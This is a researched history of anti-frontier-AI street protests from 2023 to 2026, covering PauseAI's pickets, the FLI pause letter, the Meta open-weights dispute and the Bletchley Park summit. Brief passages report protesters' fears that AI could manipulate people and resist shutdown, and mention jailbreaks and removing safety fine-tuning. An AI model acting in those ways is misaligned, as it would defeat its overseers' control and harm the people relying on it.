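# Street protests against frontier AI development, 2023 to 2026

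## What the protesters oppose and how the protests began

Since May 2023, protesters have gathered outside company offices, parliaments and summit venues to demand that developers stop, or at least pause, building more powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The first protests drew a handful of people. By 2026, marches by coalitions of several organisations were drawing hundreds in London and San Francisco. Most of the protesters fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, and most want companies to stop training stronger models until someone can show that those models are safe.

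### The fear

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the work of training stronger ones. To train a model, a company uses thousands of specialised chips to feed a huge amount of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, while software adjusts the numbers until the network makes good predictions. Engineers do not write the resulting abilities line by line, and they learn much of what a new model can do only by testing it afterwards. This is why the protesters care much more about training than about the chatbots people already use.

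Several of the leading companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a human at most mental work. Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024), podcast host Spencer Greenberg gave a rough working definition of it as an AI that is better than 99% of humans at 99% of tasks.

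Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans. Khatsenkova (2023), in *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, reported how members of the protest group PauseAI think this could happen: AI systems could soon outsmart and manipulate people, and resist being shut down. The danger grows if companies and governments have by then given such systems more autonomy and connected them to power grids or weapons.

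PauseAI's founder, the Dutch software engineer Joep Meindertsma, worries most about hacking. His example is the zero-day, a security hole that a program's makers don't know about. He told Greenberg that finding one costs about $100,000. If an AI could do it for cents, many people would have many zero-days at once. Most of them would use the knowledge to repair software, but repairs take a couple of weeks on average, and an attacker can strike in the meantime. This is an argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. An argument for extinction would also need a system that has its own aims and that nobody can switch off.

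Many people rejected even the milder version. Khatsenkova also reported that some people replied that AI was still too underdeveloped to threaten anyone's existence, and that biased and incorrect answers were the bigger problem.

### Why stop training and leave existing models in use

Meindertsma wants to halt the largest training runs but leave ChatGPT running. He thinks today's systems do some harm, but he worries most about models that do not exist yet, which could do far more. Because training creates those models, he reasons, a halt would address the main danger without taking anything away from current users.

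Meindertsma does fault developers for one problem with their current models. Users have "jailbroken" virtually every large language model on the market, using prompts to make it do things its developer had tried to prevent, such as explaining how to make a bomb. He sees this as proof that developers cannot make their systems keep to safety limits, a failure that is tolerable in a weak model but might not be in a much stronger one.

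A pause on training is also easier to police than a ban on use, because very few companies can afford the largest runs and outsiders can measure how much computation a run uses. That measurement is only a rough guide to how powerful the model will be.

Greenberg pressed Meindertsma on when the pause would end. PauseAI's condition is that developers must be able to build "provably safe" AI, and Meindertsma conceded that he did not know how to build such an AI or exactly how to define it. Greenberg pointed out that any AI able to find bugs in its owner's code can also find them in a stranger's, so proving a really useful system harmless might be impossible. He added that nobody can prove a flashlight safe either, since you can hit someone over the head with it.

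Meindertsma fell back on the argument that society can lift a pause whenever it likes but cannot undo the creation of a superhuman intelligence. Whether that is good enough depends on how likely one thinks the bad outcome is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction near zero will see a halt of unknown length, with no agreed test for ending it, as a very large sacrifice, while someone who puts it at one in ten will probably accept the vagueness.

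### GPT-4, the letter and the extinction statement

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-4 in March 2023. The speed of progress alarmed the people who would soon be protesting. In its press release for a May protest, PauseAI (2023) cited a 2020 estimate that an AI would pass university entrance exams by 2050, and said GPT-4 had already done so, 27 years early.

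The idea of a pause reached the wider public that same month through an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check compliance.

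Staff at the institute wrote the text in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. By 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported on it, the text had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI (Emad Mostaque) and Conjecture (Connor Leahy). The counter on the institute's site later reached 31,810 signatures.

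In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute admitted that some early signatures were fake, because the letter had leaked onto social media ahead of time and pranksters had added people who never signed. The institute also insisted that its request was narrow, since only a very small pool of companies would have to stop one kind of work and products already on the market could stay there.

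The institute answered the objection that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. It suspected that the laboratories would welcome a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to start one.

A letter signed by famous people had politely asked AI companies to pause training for six months. The companies kept training during those months and afterward, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. By late May 2023, PauseAI had already concluded that companies would not give up their competitive positions voluntarily, so governments would have to make them. This helps explain why people took to the streets.

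The other document of that spring was a one-sentence statement published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the statement's preamble was more than twice as long.

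The signatories notably included people building the technology. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. No leader from Meta signed. Khatsenkova put the number of signatories at about 350. She also reported that Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, scorned the statement as tech leaders overpromising their product.

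The March letter contained a concrete demand but never used the word "extinction". The closest it came was a question about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The May statement explicitly mentioned extinction but called for no particular measure, which is presumably why chief executives with training runs in progress felt able to sign it.

Protesters combined the fear with the demand. They had begun to do so before the May statement appeared, so it cannot have prompted the first pickets. But they could then quote it to anyone who called the fear science fiction, because the heads of the companies they were picketing had signed it.

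### PauseAI and its proposal

After several years of reading about AI safety, Meindertsma put his job running a software firm on hold. He founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to the group's *About Us* page. In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Goldman (2026) traced the name to the March letter and added that the Future of Life Institute has since become the group's largest single funder.

By mid-June 2023 PauseAI had nearly 300 members. Meindertsma told Khatsenkova that he saw "a real chance" of someone inventing a superintelligent machine within the next couple of months, and that he was "quite scared". This did not happen, and the case for a pause does not depend on so early a date. But his belief that it could happen so soon helps explain why he dropped everything within weeks, even though he had a company to run.

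In May 2023 the group began by asking governments, and the European Union in particular, to call a summit on the risks of AI and to pause development until society was "sufficiently prepared". In its press release, the group claimed that half of AI researchers saw a chance of 10% or more that superhuman AI would end humanity, and asked who would board an aircraft if half its engineers thought it 10% likely to crash. Campaigners have relied heavily on this comparison. It is a bit of a stretch, because AI researchers can only guess at the risk, whereas aircraft engineers have crash records to consult.

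The demands grew more exact with time. In the version of its proposal dated 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) wanted every member state of the United Nations to sign a treaty with these main parts:

- An international AI safety agency, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, would have to approve new training runs above a certain size and the release of new models.
- Developers could train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee safety. "More powerful" meant any one of three things: over 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), over 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, or abilities that the developer expects to exceed GPT-4's.
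- Inspectors would look for secret training runs by tracking chips, monitoring energy use, visiting data centres and rewarding whistleblowers.

The training limits would not apply to narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images. If nobody could ever make powerful general AI safe, the halt would be permanent.

The treaty is meant to address the worry that rivals would catch up during a pause. The Future of Life Institute could dismiss that worry because it was asking for only six months. PauseAI wants a halt for as long as it takes to make AI safe, which would give rivals enough time to catch up unless the halt bound everyone. It says individual countries should act immediately, especially the United States, where nearly all the leading companies are based, but it does not expect any country to keep up a pause alone for long.

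Some of PauseAI's numbers are tentative. It gives the example of requiring the agency's approval from a billion parameters, a thousandth of the size at which the safety guarantee applies. The long-term measures are more drastic than the word "pause" suggests. Training gets cheaper every year, and PauseAI expects that a few thousand dollars, or even a home computer, could eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Keeping track of chips would then be useless, so the group proposes that governments consider limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving computer hardware. A reader who favors a short pause could reasonably object to these limits.

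PauseAI does not oppose AI as such. Its stated values include "Using AI is ok", and it uses AI models to translate its website. Members may worry about extinction, cyberattacks or the health of democracy, as long as they agree on the pause.

PauseAI expects every protester to follow its code of conduct. Participants promise to refrain from physical and verbal aggression, obey the law and follow police instructions unless these conflict with their own rights or safety. They also promise to report anyone who breaks the code, and to talk about solutions more than doom. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, and in 2024 they launched their own group, StopAI. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman that she "kicked them out."

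Meindertsma had modest hopes for the protests. He told Greenberg that journalists cover a protest, people share it and talk about it, and the public conversation shifts a little. On that theory, a protest's success depends mostly on press coverage rather than size, so even a picket of seven people can be worth holding if a reporter comes.

### What counts as a protest

In this history, a protest is a public gathering that demands a stop, pause or limit to the building of more powerful AI. Blockades, hunger strikes outside a company's offices and two people holding a placard all count, but petitions and meetings with legislators do not. An event counts regardless of who organised it. PauseAI, for example, includes two protests that it marks as not officially its own in its list of protests from 2023. Organisers, reporters and police can give different numbers for the same crowd, so a turnout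 figure means little unless its source is named.

Residents who object to a data centre's use of water, artists who want payment for work that companies trained on, and employees who oppose a military contract are all protesting about AI, but a company could satisfy any of them and go on training stronger models. In 2026 such protests became harder to separate from protests against frontier development. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* described a London march that February whose participants had come over safety, labour, art and democracy, and many of whom brought up data centres and water. One of PauseAI's (2026) partners in the march, a new organisation named Pull the Plug, concentrates on harm from current AI products. This report includes the march because PauseAI UK was there to call for a global pause, but not all the marchers necessarily supported one.

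## May to August 2023: the first pickets in London, San Francisco and Brussels

PauseAI lists eleven protests between 19 May and 11 August 2023, six of them in London. The ones that reporters counted were small, with two people outside Google DeepMind, five outside a Microsoft office in Brussels and about half a dozen at University College London. Protesters mostly went where the head of an AI company was speaking or politicians were about to discuss AI, and they usually planned to stay for an hour or two.

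### Which protest came first

The earliest entry on the list is a picket of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in King's Cross, London, from 19 to 22 May. *Watch out! The robots are coming* (Foot, 2023) described two campaigners with a banner and a table of academic papers and chocolate brownies. They were Alistair Stewart, a 27-year-old master's student, and Joseph Miller, a 23-year-old AI research engineer.

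Stewart told Foot that people who used to expect human-level AI in decades were now talking about years or even months. He thought AI was "plausibly a bigger threat to humanity's existence than climate change", and also mentioned job losses and the damage done by social media algorithms. Miller worried about "take-off", in which an AI able to improve itself would make a smarter AI, which would make an even smarter one, until progress no longer ran at a human pace. Both stressed that they were not singling out DeepMind. Foot could not get a comment from the company, so he quoted its website's promise to act as "responsible pioneers".

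Miller was director of PauseAI UK when he told the story again in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). He said Stewart had organised the first protest and "I showed up. There were just the two of us." This matches Foot's count in 2023.

PauseAI's website calls the Brussels protest of 23 May 2023 "our first public action", but the protest took place four days after the DeepMind picket began and three days after a picket at OpenAI in San Francisco. Evidence links PauseAI to both earlier pickets. The group advertised the DeepMind picket under its own name, and the politics reporter who covered the Brussels protest credited it with both.

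The most charitable reading is that Brussels was the first protest arranged by PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, and the people around him in the Netherlands. In May 2023 PauseAI was little more than a chat server, and someone like Stewart could organise a protest in another country and use the name. On that reading, Stewart and Miller held the first PauseAI protest. Foot's article also called the DeepMind picket the "first ever" demonstration against AI, a much bigger claim that is practically impossible to check.

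Much less is known about the San Francisco picket. *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023) called for a three-day protest at OpenAI's headquarters on 18th Street, starting at 1 pm on 20 May. The organisers wanted to raise awareness of uncontrolled AI development and to urge an international safety summit. Foot mentioned a San Francisco protest, but did not say how many people came or whether it lasted all three days. 20 May was a Saturday, so the protesters probably met few OpenAI employees before Monday.

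### Five people outside Microsoft

The Brussels protest had the best press coverage of the three. Volpicelli (2023) counted five PauseAI members outside Microsoft's lobbying office on the morning of 23 May, in his Politico report *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*. Microsoft was hosting an event on AI there. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was also in Brussels that week to meet legislators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman was touring European capitals. PauseAI wanted governments to act, and it had good reason to protest in Brussels because the European Union was working on its AI Act, a law that could restrict risky uses of AI and over which American technology companies were lobbying hard.

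In its call for the protest, PauseAI said it had picked Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, which was building the most powerful models. Microsoft was also racing Google and Anthropic, and PauseAI argued that such a race rewards companies for making their systems more capable and for spending as little effort as possible on safety. It thought Microsoft was "in a good position to take responsibility and support a pause".

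That last hope is hard to reconcile with the rest of PauseAI's reasoning. The group had already given up on companies stopping voluntarily. In its press release for the protest, it added that a single country would also hesitate to stop first, so governments needed a summit to agree on a pause together. Meindertsma made the same argument to Khatsenkova a few weeks later: "We can't just ask nicely for companies to stop". On this view, Microsoft could do little by itself, but its office was a useful place to address governments from, particularly with reporters in town for the executives.

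One protester carried a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable." *Update from Campaign for AI Safety*, a newsletter by Samoylov, an allied campaigner, included the slogan "Build AI safely or don't build AI at all." The demands differ slightly, because the first is tied to a particular level of risk and people can dispute whether the risk really is 10%. The second puts the burden on the developer whatever the number, which is closer to the proposal PauseAI later wrote down.

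Meindertsma, the 31-year-old head of the software firm Ontola, told Volpicelli that he first started to worry about AI after hearing a talk by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed him to set up a group on the chat service Discord. He was most scared by seeing AI improve quickly without "the same rate of progress in AI alignment", the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Another protester, Ruben Dieleman, worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation concerned with threats that could wipe out humanity. A third said he was a robotics student but would not give his name. Meindertsma said most members worked in technology or had a background in AI safety.

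Most of the protesters knew the field or worked close to it, and they were protesting about harm they expected AI to do rather than harm it had already done to them.

Microsoft responded with a statement that it was "optimistic" about AI and that everyone building, deploying or using it had "a collective obligation to do so responsibly". The statement did not address the request for a pause, and sharing the obligation with all users of AI is convenient for a company that sells it. A meeting Meindertsma had arranged with a European Commission cabinet official for that same Tuesday was postponed.

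PauseAI, whose Discord had about 140 members at the time, told Volpicelli that no interest groups or sponsors were behind it. It could no longer say this after it took money from the Future of Life Institute. Five people on a street corner still got an article in Politico, which fits Meindertsma's theory that coverage matters more than the size of a protest. It was also an unusually good month to seek coverage, because ChatGPT was new and reporters were looking for people who were afraid of it.

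### Following Sam Altman

The day after Brussels, Altman spoke at University College London (UCL). *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance* (Kahn, 2023) describes a queue for the 985-seat hall that ran up several flights of stairs and most of the way down a city block, past half a dozen young men with signs telling OpenAI to give up on AGI. One of them used a megaphone to accuse Altman of having a Messiah complex. *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause* (Vincent, 2023) also describes "a handful of protesters", among them Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student of solar geoengineering and existential risk. Futerman said that Altman might be "selling a grift", and that he hoped he was.

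Given what he believed, it made sense to hope that Altman was exaggerating what OpenAI could build, because the worst outcome would then be that investors lost money.

Stewart helped to organise this protest too. He told Kahn that the group wanted no AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had "solved alignment". As he had outside DeepMind, he named present harms (bias, misinformation, lost jobs) as well as extinction. He also cited a survey in which 48% of AI experts saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or another grave threat. This is probably the survey behind the claim in PauseAI's press releases about half of AI researchers and the end of humanity. Stewart's version is weaker because the 10% covers other disasters as well as extinction.

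Sources disagree about who organised the UCL protest. Stewart told Kahn that his group had no affiliation with PauseAI, though they shared many goals, and PauseAI marks the UCL entry on its list as "not officially PauseAI". The Campaign for AI Safety, another group that wanted a moratorium, credited the protest to PauseAI a few weeks later. Some people were involved with both Stewart's group and PauseAI. Stewart had been at the PauseAI picket of DeepMind only days before the UCL protest, and PauseAI named him as the contact for a protest in July.

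Inside the hall, Altman shared some of the protesters' fears. He said that regulators should treat the largest systems at least as seriously as nuclear material, and that global rules would probably be appropriate if someone built a superintelligence. But he had become more hopeful that people could control it. He had once imagined a single extremely capable and very dangerous system, but now expected billions or trillions of copies of ever better tools, each helping someone to do more. Superintelligence would emerge from the resulting science and products.

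This does not really answer Miller's worry about AI that improves itself, since a tool that helps everyone do more research would also help with AI research. OpenAI's other reason for carrying on, as quoted by PauseAI, was that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence". This was the clearest disagreement between the two sides. Both thought superintelligence could be a catastrophe, but OpenAI thought somebody would build it anyway.

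Altman apparently also talked to protesters in person. Business Insider, citing The Guardian, reported that students with signs reading "stop the AGI suicide race" protested when he spoke to an Oxford University business society in May, and that he went over afterwards and debated one of them. This may not have been the UCL protest. According to VC Cafe's *Impressions from Sam Altman's talk in London* (2023), the Oxford society held its event at a London hotel on 23 May, the day before his UCL talk. Either there was another protest that PauseAI did not list, or Business Insider attached the UCL protesters to the wrong talk, which would have been an easy mistake because an Oxford student protested at UCL. There is no sign that Altman promised the protesters anything.

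Protesters met Altman's tour again in Melbourne on 16 June. PauseAI (2023) asked people to stand at the main entrance of the convention centre as his audience arrived, and to return at 4:30 pm when it left. In its press release, PauseAI urged the Australian government to lead on a pause and to push for one at the safety summit Britain had announced. It also claimed that "virtually all AI labs" had signed the extinction statement of 30 May, though the signatories were individuals, not companies.

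The release cited a survey of AI safety researchers whose estimates of extinction risk ranged from 2% to 98%, with an average of 30%. PauseAI admitted that there was no consensus. The average means very little when estimates vary this much, though a reader who accepts only the lowest might still think a 2% risk is far too high. Michael Huang organised the protest, and *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (Samoylov, 2023) put the turnout at "several activists".

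### The Campaign for AI Safety

Much of what is known about the smaller protests comes from these newsletters. Nik Samoylov wrote many of them for the Campaign for AI Safety, which did much of its political work in Australia. The campaign advertised PauseAI's protests, sent its readers to PauseAI's Discord and reported on the protests afterwards. It was therefore a sympathetic source, which tended to call almost every picket "powerful" and rarely said how many people had come.

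The campaign put most of its effort into other work, including running billboards in San Francisco, answering government consultations and holding a competition for law students to draft a treaty on a moratorium. It also tested slogans on the public and found that people, especially older people, responded poorly to the phrase "God-like AI".

The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) told supporters that it had A$37.33 in the bank at the end of June. Its petitions drew few signatures. One to the Australian parliament had 53 in late June, which was apparently enough, because the petition reached the House on 31 July and went on to the minister for industry and science. A British petition for a global moratorium, started by Greg Colbourn, had 38 signatures in one newsletter and 40 in a later one.

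Yet in a poll that the Campaign for AI Safety commissioned from the Australian firm Roy Morgan, 57% of Australians said that AI created more problems than it solved, and one in five expected a risk of human extinction from AI within two decades. The result calls for some caution because a campaign paid for the poll, but even a much lower figure would mean millions of worried Australians, and 53 of them had signed. Answering a poll takes little time and no commitment, and the protesters had not yet found a way to get worried people to join them on the street.

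### Asking governments

From June the protests mostly targeted governments. The first was a candlelit vigil outside the United Nations headquarters in New York on the evening of 3 June. PauseAI described it as a vigil "of hope" at which people would urge governments to organise a summit. It probably took place, because PauseAI's list of past protests includes it but omits a New York protest that was planned for 18 July and then cancelled. Attendance is unknown.

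On 8 June, the day after the British government announced an AI summit, PauseAI called a protest in Parliament Square, London, to demand a summit on pausing AI.

The British government's agreement to host a meeting on AI gave PauseAI the main thing it had been asking for, less than three weeks after the first picket. It would be a mistake to credit the pickets. Members of the European Parliament had already called for an international conference on AI in April, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was meeting the heads of AI companies, including Altman on the evening of the UCL talk. When Sunak promised to look into existential risk, even Samoylov, who was as friendly to PauseAI as anyone, congratulated the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, and a professor named Krueger, but didn't mention the protesters. The government also hadn't agreed to a pause, though others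 could propose one at the meeting.

PauseAI now needed a new demand. Its next London protest, on 29 June, was outside the Office for AI, the government unit responsible for AI policy. In its call for the protest, PauseAI (2023) objected to how Sunak had introduced a new AI safety taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. He had tweeted that the taskforce would also "dramatically speed up UK AI capability". But Ian Hogarth, his choice to lead it, had recently written an article headlined "We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI". PauseAI used this contradiction to argue that Britain should pause on its own before the summit met.

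PauseAI had changed its mind, or at least its emphasis. In May it had said that a national pause would be difficult because no country wanted to go first. In mid-June Meindertsma was still telling Khatsenkova that a national pause would meet "a lot of arguments against". Now unnamed PauseAI protesters said that a global pause would become "far more likely" if Britain went first. A country that stops alone might shame others into following, or it might lose its place to them. Britain was home to DeepMind, but OpenAI, which was building the most powerful models, was American, and a British pause would have left it free to carry on.

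Two weeks later, PauseAI renewed its request for a global pause. It called a one-hour protest on 13 July outside the ministry of the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, who was to chair the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI on 18 July. PauseAI (2023) urged the council to halt the largest training runs worldwide, arguing that the council was one of very few bodies that could produce a treaty to do so. It also criticised the British ambassador to the UN, Barbara Woodward, for saying that AI "is not itself an actor", which it took as proof that officials did not understand the technology.

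That was a slightly unfair reading of one sentence, but the disagreement matters. If AI is only ever a tool, governments need to worry about the people who use it. PauseAI mainly feared a system that would act on its own and escape human control, and rules about users would do little to prevent that.

Protesters returned to the ministry on 18 July. PauseAI (2023) posted that day that its protest had taken place during the council's meeting. The Campaign for AI Safety confirmed both July protests but gave no attendance figures for either.

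The last protest of the summer was in The Hague on 11 August, a month after the date first planned for a protest in the Netherlands. No visiting executive or political meeting seems to have prompted it. Activists spent an hour in the late afternoon giving speeches, handing out flyers to local residents and calling on the Dutch government to make the risks of AI a priority. By then PauseAI was planning protests in several countries for the autumn, before the British summit.

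## September to November 2023: Meta, the first international day and Bletchley Park

The next protest after The Hague had a narrower aim than a pause: to stop Meta letting anyone download its AI models. Protesters gathered outside the company's office on Howard Street in San Francisco at 4 pm on Friday 29 September 2023. One banner read "Don't open source doomsday", according to DailyAI. The organiser, Holly Elmore, later led PauseAI US, but PauseAI lists the protest as "not officially PauseAI".

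Elmore had a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and had worked at a think tank. She had heard the arguments about AI risk for ten years without working on the subject. In an early 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she said that people in AI safety had stayed away from public campaigning because they thought the public wouldn't understand the issue and politicians would think them crazy. Polls after the Future of Life Institute's letter showed wide support for regulation, so she decided this reasoning was out of date. Other people were less keen than she had expected, and she ended up organising the protests herself.

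Michaël Trazzi, who interviewed Elmore, asked whether ten people had come to the Meta protest. Elmore, the organiser, said 25, and Trazzi admitted he had not counted. If her figure is right, the crowd was five times the size of the one in Brussels.

### Why the protesters called the release irreversible

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI and Google keep their models' weights on their own computers. Customers use the models through an API, a connection that carries their requests to the company and returns the answers. The company can therefore filter requests and answers, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without these controls and train it further. People call a model with downloadable weights "open-weight" or, more loosely, "open source".

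In February 2023, Meta released its LLaMA language models only to researchers, but the weights leaked within weeks, according to an IEEE Spectrum report excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*. Guzman (2023) reported that Meta said it would continue open research despite the leak. In July, it released the successor, Llama 2, free for research and commercial use. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*, noted that OpenAI had also once been open with its models but had come to think this was "just not wise".

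Elmore called Meta's policy "irreversible proliferation". In the press release that became insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), she explained that OpenAI could switch off a model it found to be dangerous. Meta could not do this with Llama 2, because it could not recall the copies on other people's computers.

The protesters also argued that nobody could make an open-weight model stay safe. Developers usually finish a model with fine-tuning, which is extra training that teaches it, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can train those refusals away. With Llama 2 they did not need to, because Meta had also published a base version without safety fine-tuning.

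According to the press release, researchers had found that language models could help people scale up phishing, plan biological attacks and make dangerous chemicals. Peter Park, a postdoctoral fellow at MIT, added that people were already misusing open models to make pornography of others without their consent, and he expected fraud and propaganda to become much easier.

Elmore wanted governments to regulate AI like medicines or aircraft, requiring developers to show that a model was safe before releasing it. She objected in particular to Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. By her account, he was not worried about bad actors getting powerful AI, even superhuman AI, because he thought good AIs would defeat bad ones.

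The protesters' case was weakest on Llama 2 itself. Elmore's announcement, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (2023), began by calling Meta's models "fundamentally unsafe". Some people who shared her fears told her beforehand that this was a mistake, because Llama 2 was nowhere near capable of causing the disasters they worried about, and passers-by might think the protest was about chatbots being rude. They advised her to attack the policy of releasing weights, which would matter more with every stronger model. She also made this argument to reporters, and it is the better one because it depends only on Meta keeping to its policy as its models improved, not on what Llama 2 could do.

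### What defenders of open models replied

Meta does not seem to have answered the protesters directly. The closest thing to a reply came on 31 October (New America, *Responsible Use*, 2023), when LeCun and his Meta colleague Joelle Pineau were among the first signatories of Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which eventually gathered 1,821 signatures. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but said that the same was true of closed ones and that public access and scrutiny had repeatedly made technology safer. They also warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power in a few hands.

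Another signatory, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, had already questioned how much harm open weights would add. He said in Vox's *Why Meta is giving away its extremely powerful AI model* (2023) that the hard part of a misinformation campaign was distributing the material and persuading people, and that AI had made neither easier. LeCun recommended the article as a balanced view.

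Narayanan's argument is a good answer to Park's warning about propaganda, but a much weaker one to the fear of chemical or biological attacks, where an attacker might lack knowledge and would not need to persuade anyone.

The argument that outside scrutiny makes open models safer also has a gap. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary open-source software, the maintainers can publish a repair and honest users will install it. The protesters were worried about dishonest users, who would keep the old copy. Openness can therefore help make later models safer, but it doesn't fix copies people already have.

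The argument about power is harder to dismiss. If only two or three companies hold the strongest models, everyone else has to trust them, and the protesters had spent the summer arguing that nobody should. A pause would avoid the choice between open and closed models, since nobody would build the stronger ones. The leak of the first LLaMA also suggests that a ban on publishing weights would not be enough, because Meta had tried to restrict access to those weights and failed.

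Elmore came to prefer the broader demand for a more practical reason. Even before the protest, she was finding it hard to explain irreversible proliferation to people who did not know what model weights were. She planned to return to "pause" because people could support it whatever harm they feared from AI.

Meta kept releasing its models' weights. In December 2024, Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president, told a conference that a world in which companies "enclose AI and have an API for intelligence" was a ridiculous idea (Hays, 2024).

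### 21 October: the first coordinated day

Three weeks after the Meta protest, PauseAI held its first coordinated protest day, with demonstrations in several countries on Saturday 21 October. It chose the date because the British government's AI Safety Summit was due to open at Bletchley Park on 1 November. *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023), a newspaper preview, described the London gathering in Parliament Square Gardens as the group's "biggest protest yet".

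The announcements differ on the number of cities. PauseAI's (2023) press release promised simultaneous protests in eight countries, in San Francisco, London, The Hague, Jerusalem, Melbourne, Ottawa, Berlin and Copenhagen. The day before the event, Elmore (2023), in *TOMORROW*, listed seven places in six countries, leaving out Jerusalem and Berlin and adding Boston. She still spoke of seven protests when Trazzi interviewed her months later, so seven is probably right. The war that began in Israel on 7 October may explain why Jerusalem was dropped.

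PauseAI did not run all of the protests. A group called Align the World organised the one in Ottawa, and Elmore organised the one in San Francisco, where protesters in orange shirts gathered in a park.

All the cities shared one set of demands:

- Policymakers should not let companies build a superintelligence, and their rules and hardware restrictions should apply before training starts.
- Companies should say publicly that they support a pause in principle, even if competition keeps them from stopping alone.
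- People invited to the summit should put safety ahead of economic growth.

PauseAI wanted rules to apply before training because it is very hard to control the spread of a capability once it exists. The Meta dispute was about a specific case of this problem.

The request to companies was milder than anything PauseAI had asked of Microsoft in May, since a chief executive could meet it without halting any training runs. It was still a clever request, because several chief executives had signed the extinction statement, and any who refused would have to explain why they were unwilling even to wish for a pause.

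PauseAI predicted the largest protest for an AI moratorium "by a wide margin", but nobody appears to have published a total or a count for each city. One participant in San Francisco put the crowd there at 30 to 40, estimated that they already knew 80% of the protesters from the Bay Area's AI safety circles, and guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people noticed the protest as they walked or drove past. Seven protests of that size would have totaled roughly 250 people, but nothing suggests that the other cities matched San Francisco, where far more people work on AI. The day was probably still the largest protest of its kind up to then, because the earlier ones were so small.

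Elmore was recruiting from a community in which many people disliked the idea of protesting, and this, rather than a lack of money, kept the numbers down. She said that the Meta protest and the San Francisco protest in October had each cost about $2,000, not counting her salary. She told Trazzi that technology workers often found protesting embarrassing, or thought that a clever person should earn money or strike a backroom deal instead. Even *The International PauseAI Protest*, a post promoting the day, listed reasons to stay at home: protests might not work, "pause" might be the wrong message, and people who could do research might have better uses for their time.

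Elmore answered that people outside this community could not make sense of it. They heard that AI might kill everyone, and then saw the people who said so working for the companies that were building it. She asked Trazzi to imagine climate activists and oil executives going to the same parties and dating one another. She said a protest at least made clear who was on which side.

The wider public was hard to reach. A YouGov poll for Control AI, a group campaigning in London before the summit, found that 60% of Britons supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. But Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported in the same newsletter that Greg Colbourn's British petition for a moratorium had 48 signatures, only eight more than in the summer.

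### 1 November: outside the fence at Bletchley Park

The summit was the meeting PauseAI had called for in May, but it did not have the agenda PauseAI wanted. In its call for a protest at the summit gates, PauseAI (2023) praised Britain for acknowledging "virtually every risk from AI", funding safety work and announcing an AI Safety Institute. It then asked for an immediate and indefinite pause on frontier AI research and development.

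The British government had already turned this down. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had said that a pause "now would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls" from the meeting.

PauseAI thought the government was relying on old forecasts, and accused it of being confident that there was plenty of time. It said the expected date of the first AGI on the prediction site Metaculus had moved from 2047 to 2026 in eighteen months. Forecasts that change this much are poor evidence for any particular date, but they are also a poor basis for that confidence.

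*What happens in Bletchley, stays in…* (Rowley, 2023) describes high metal fences, roadblocks and steady rain, with dozens of police on foot, bicycles and horses. Rowley could not get close enough to see the grass. The protesters' placards read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". Neither Rowley nor PauseAI said how many protesters there were. A large crowd was unlikely because the summit fell on a Wednesday, about 50 miles from London.

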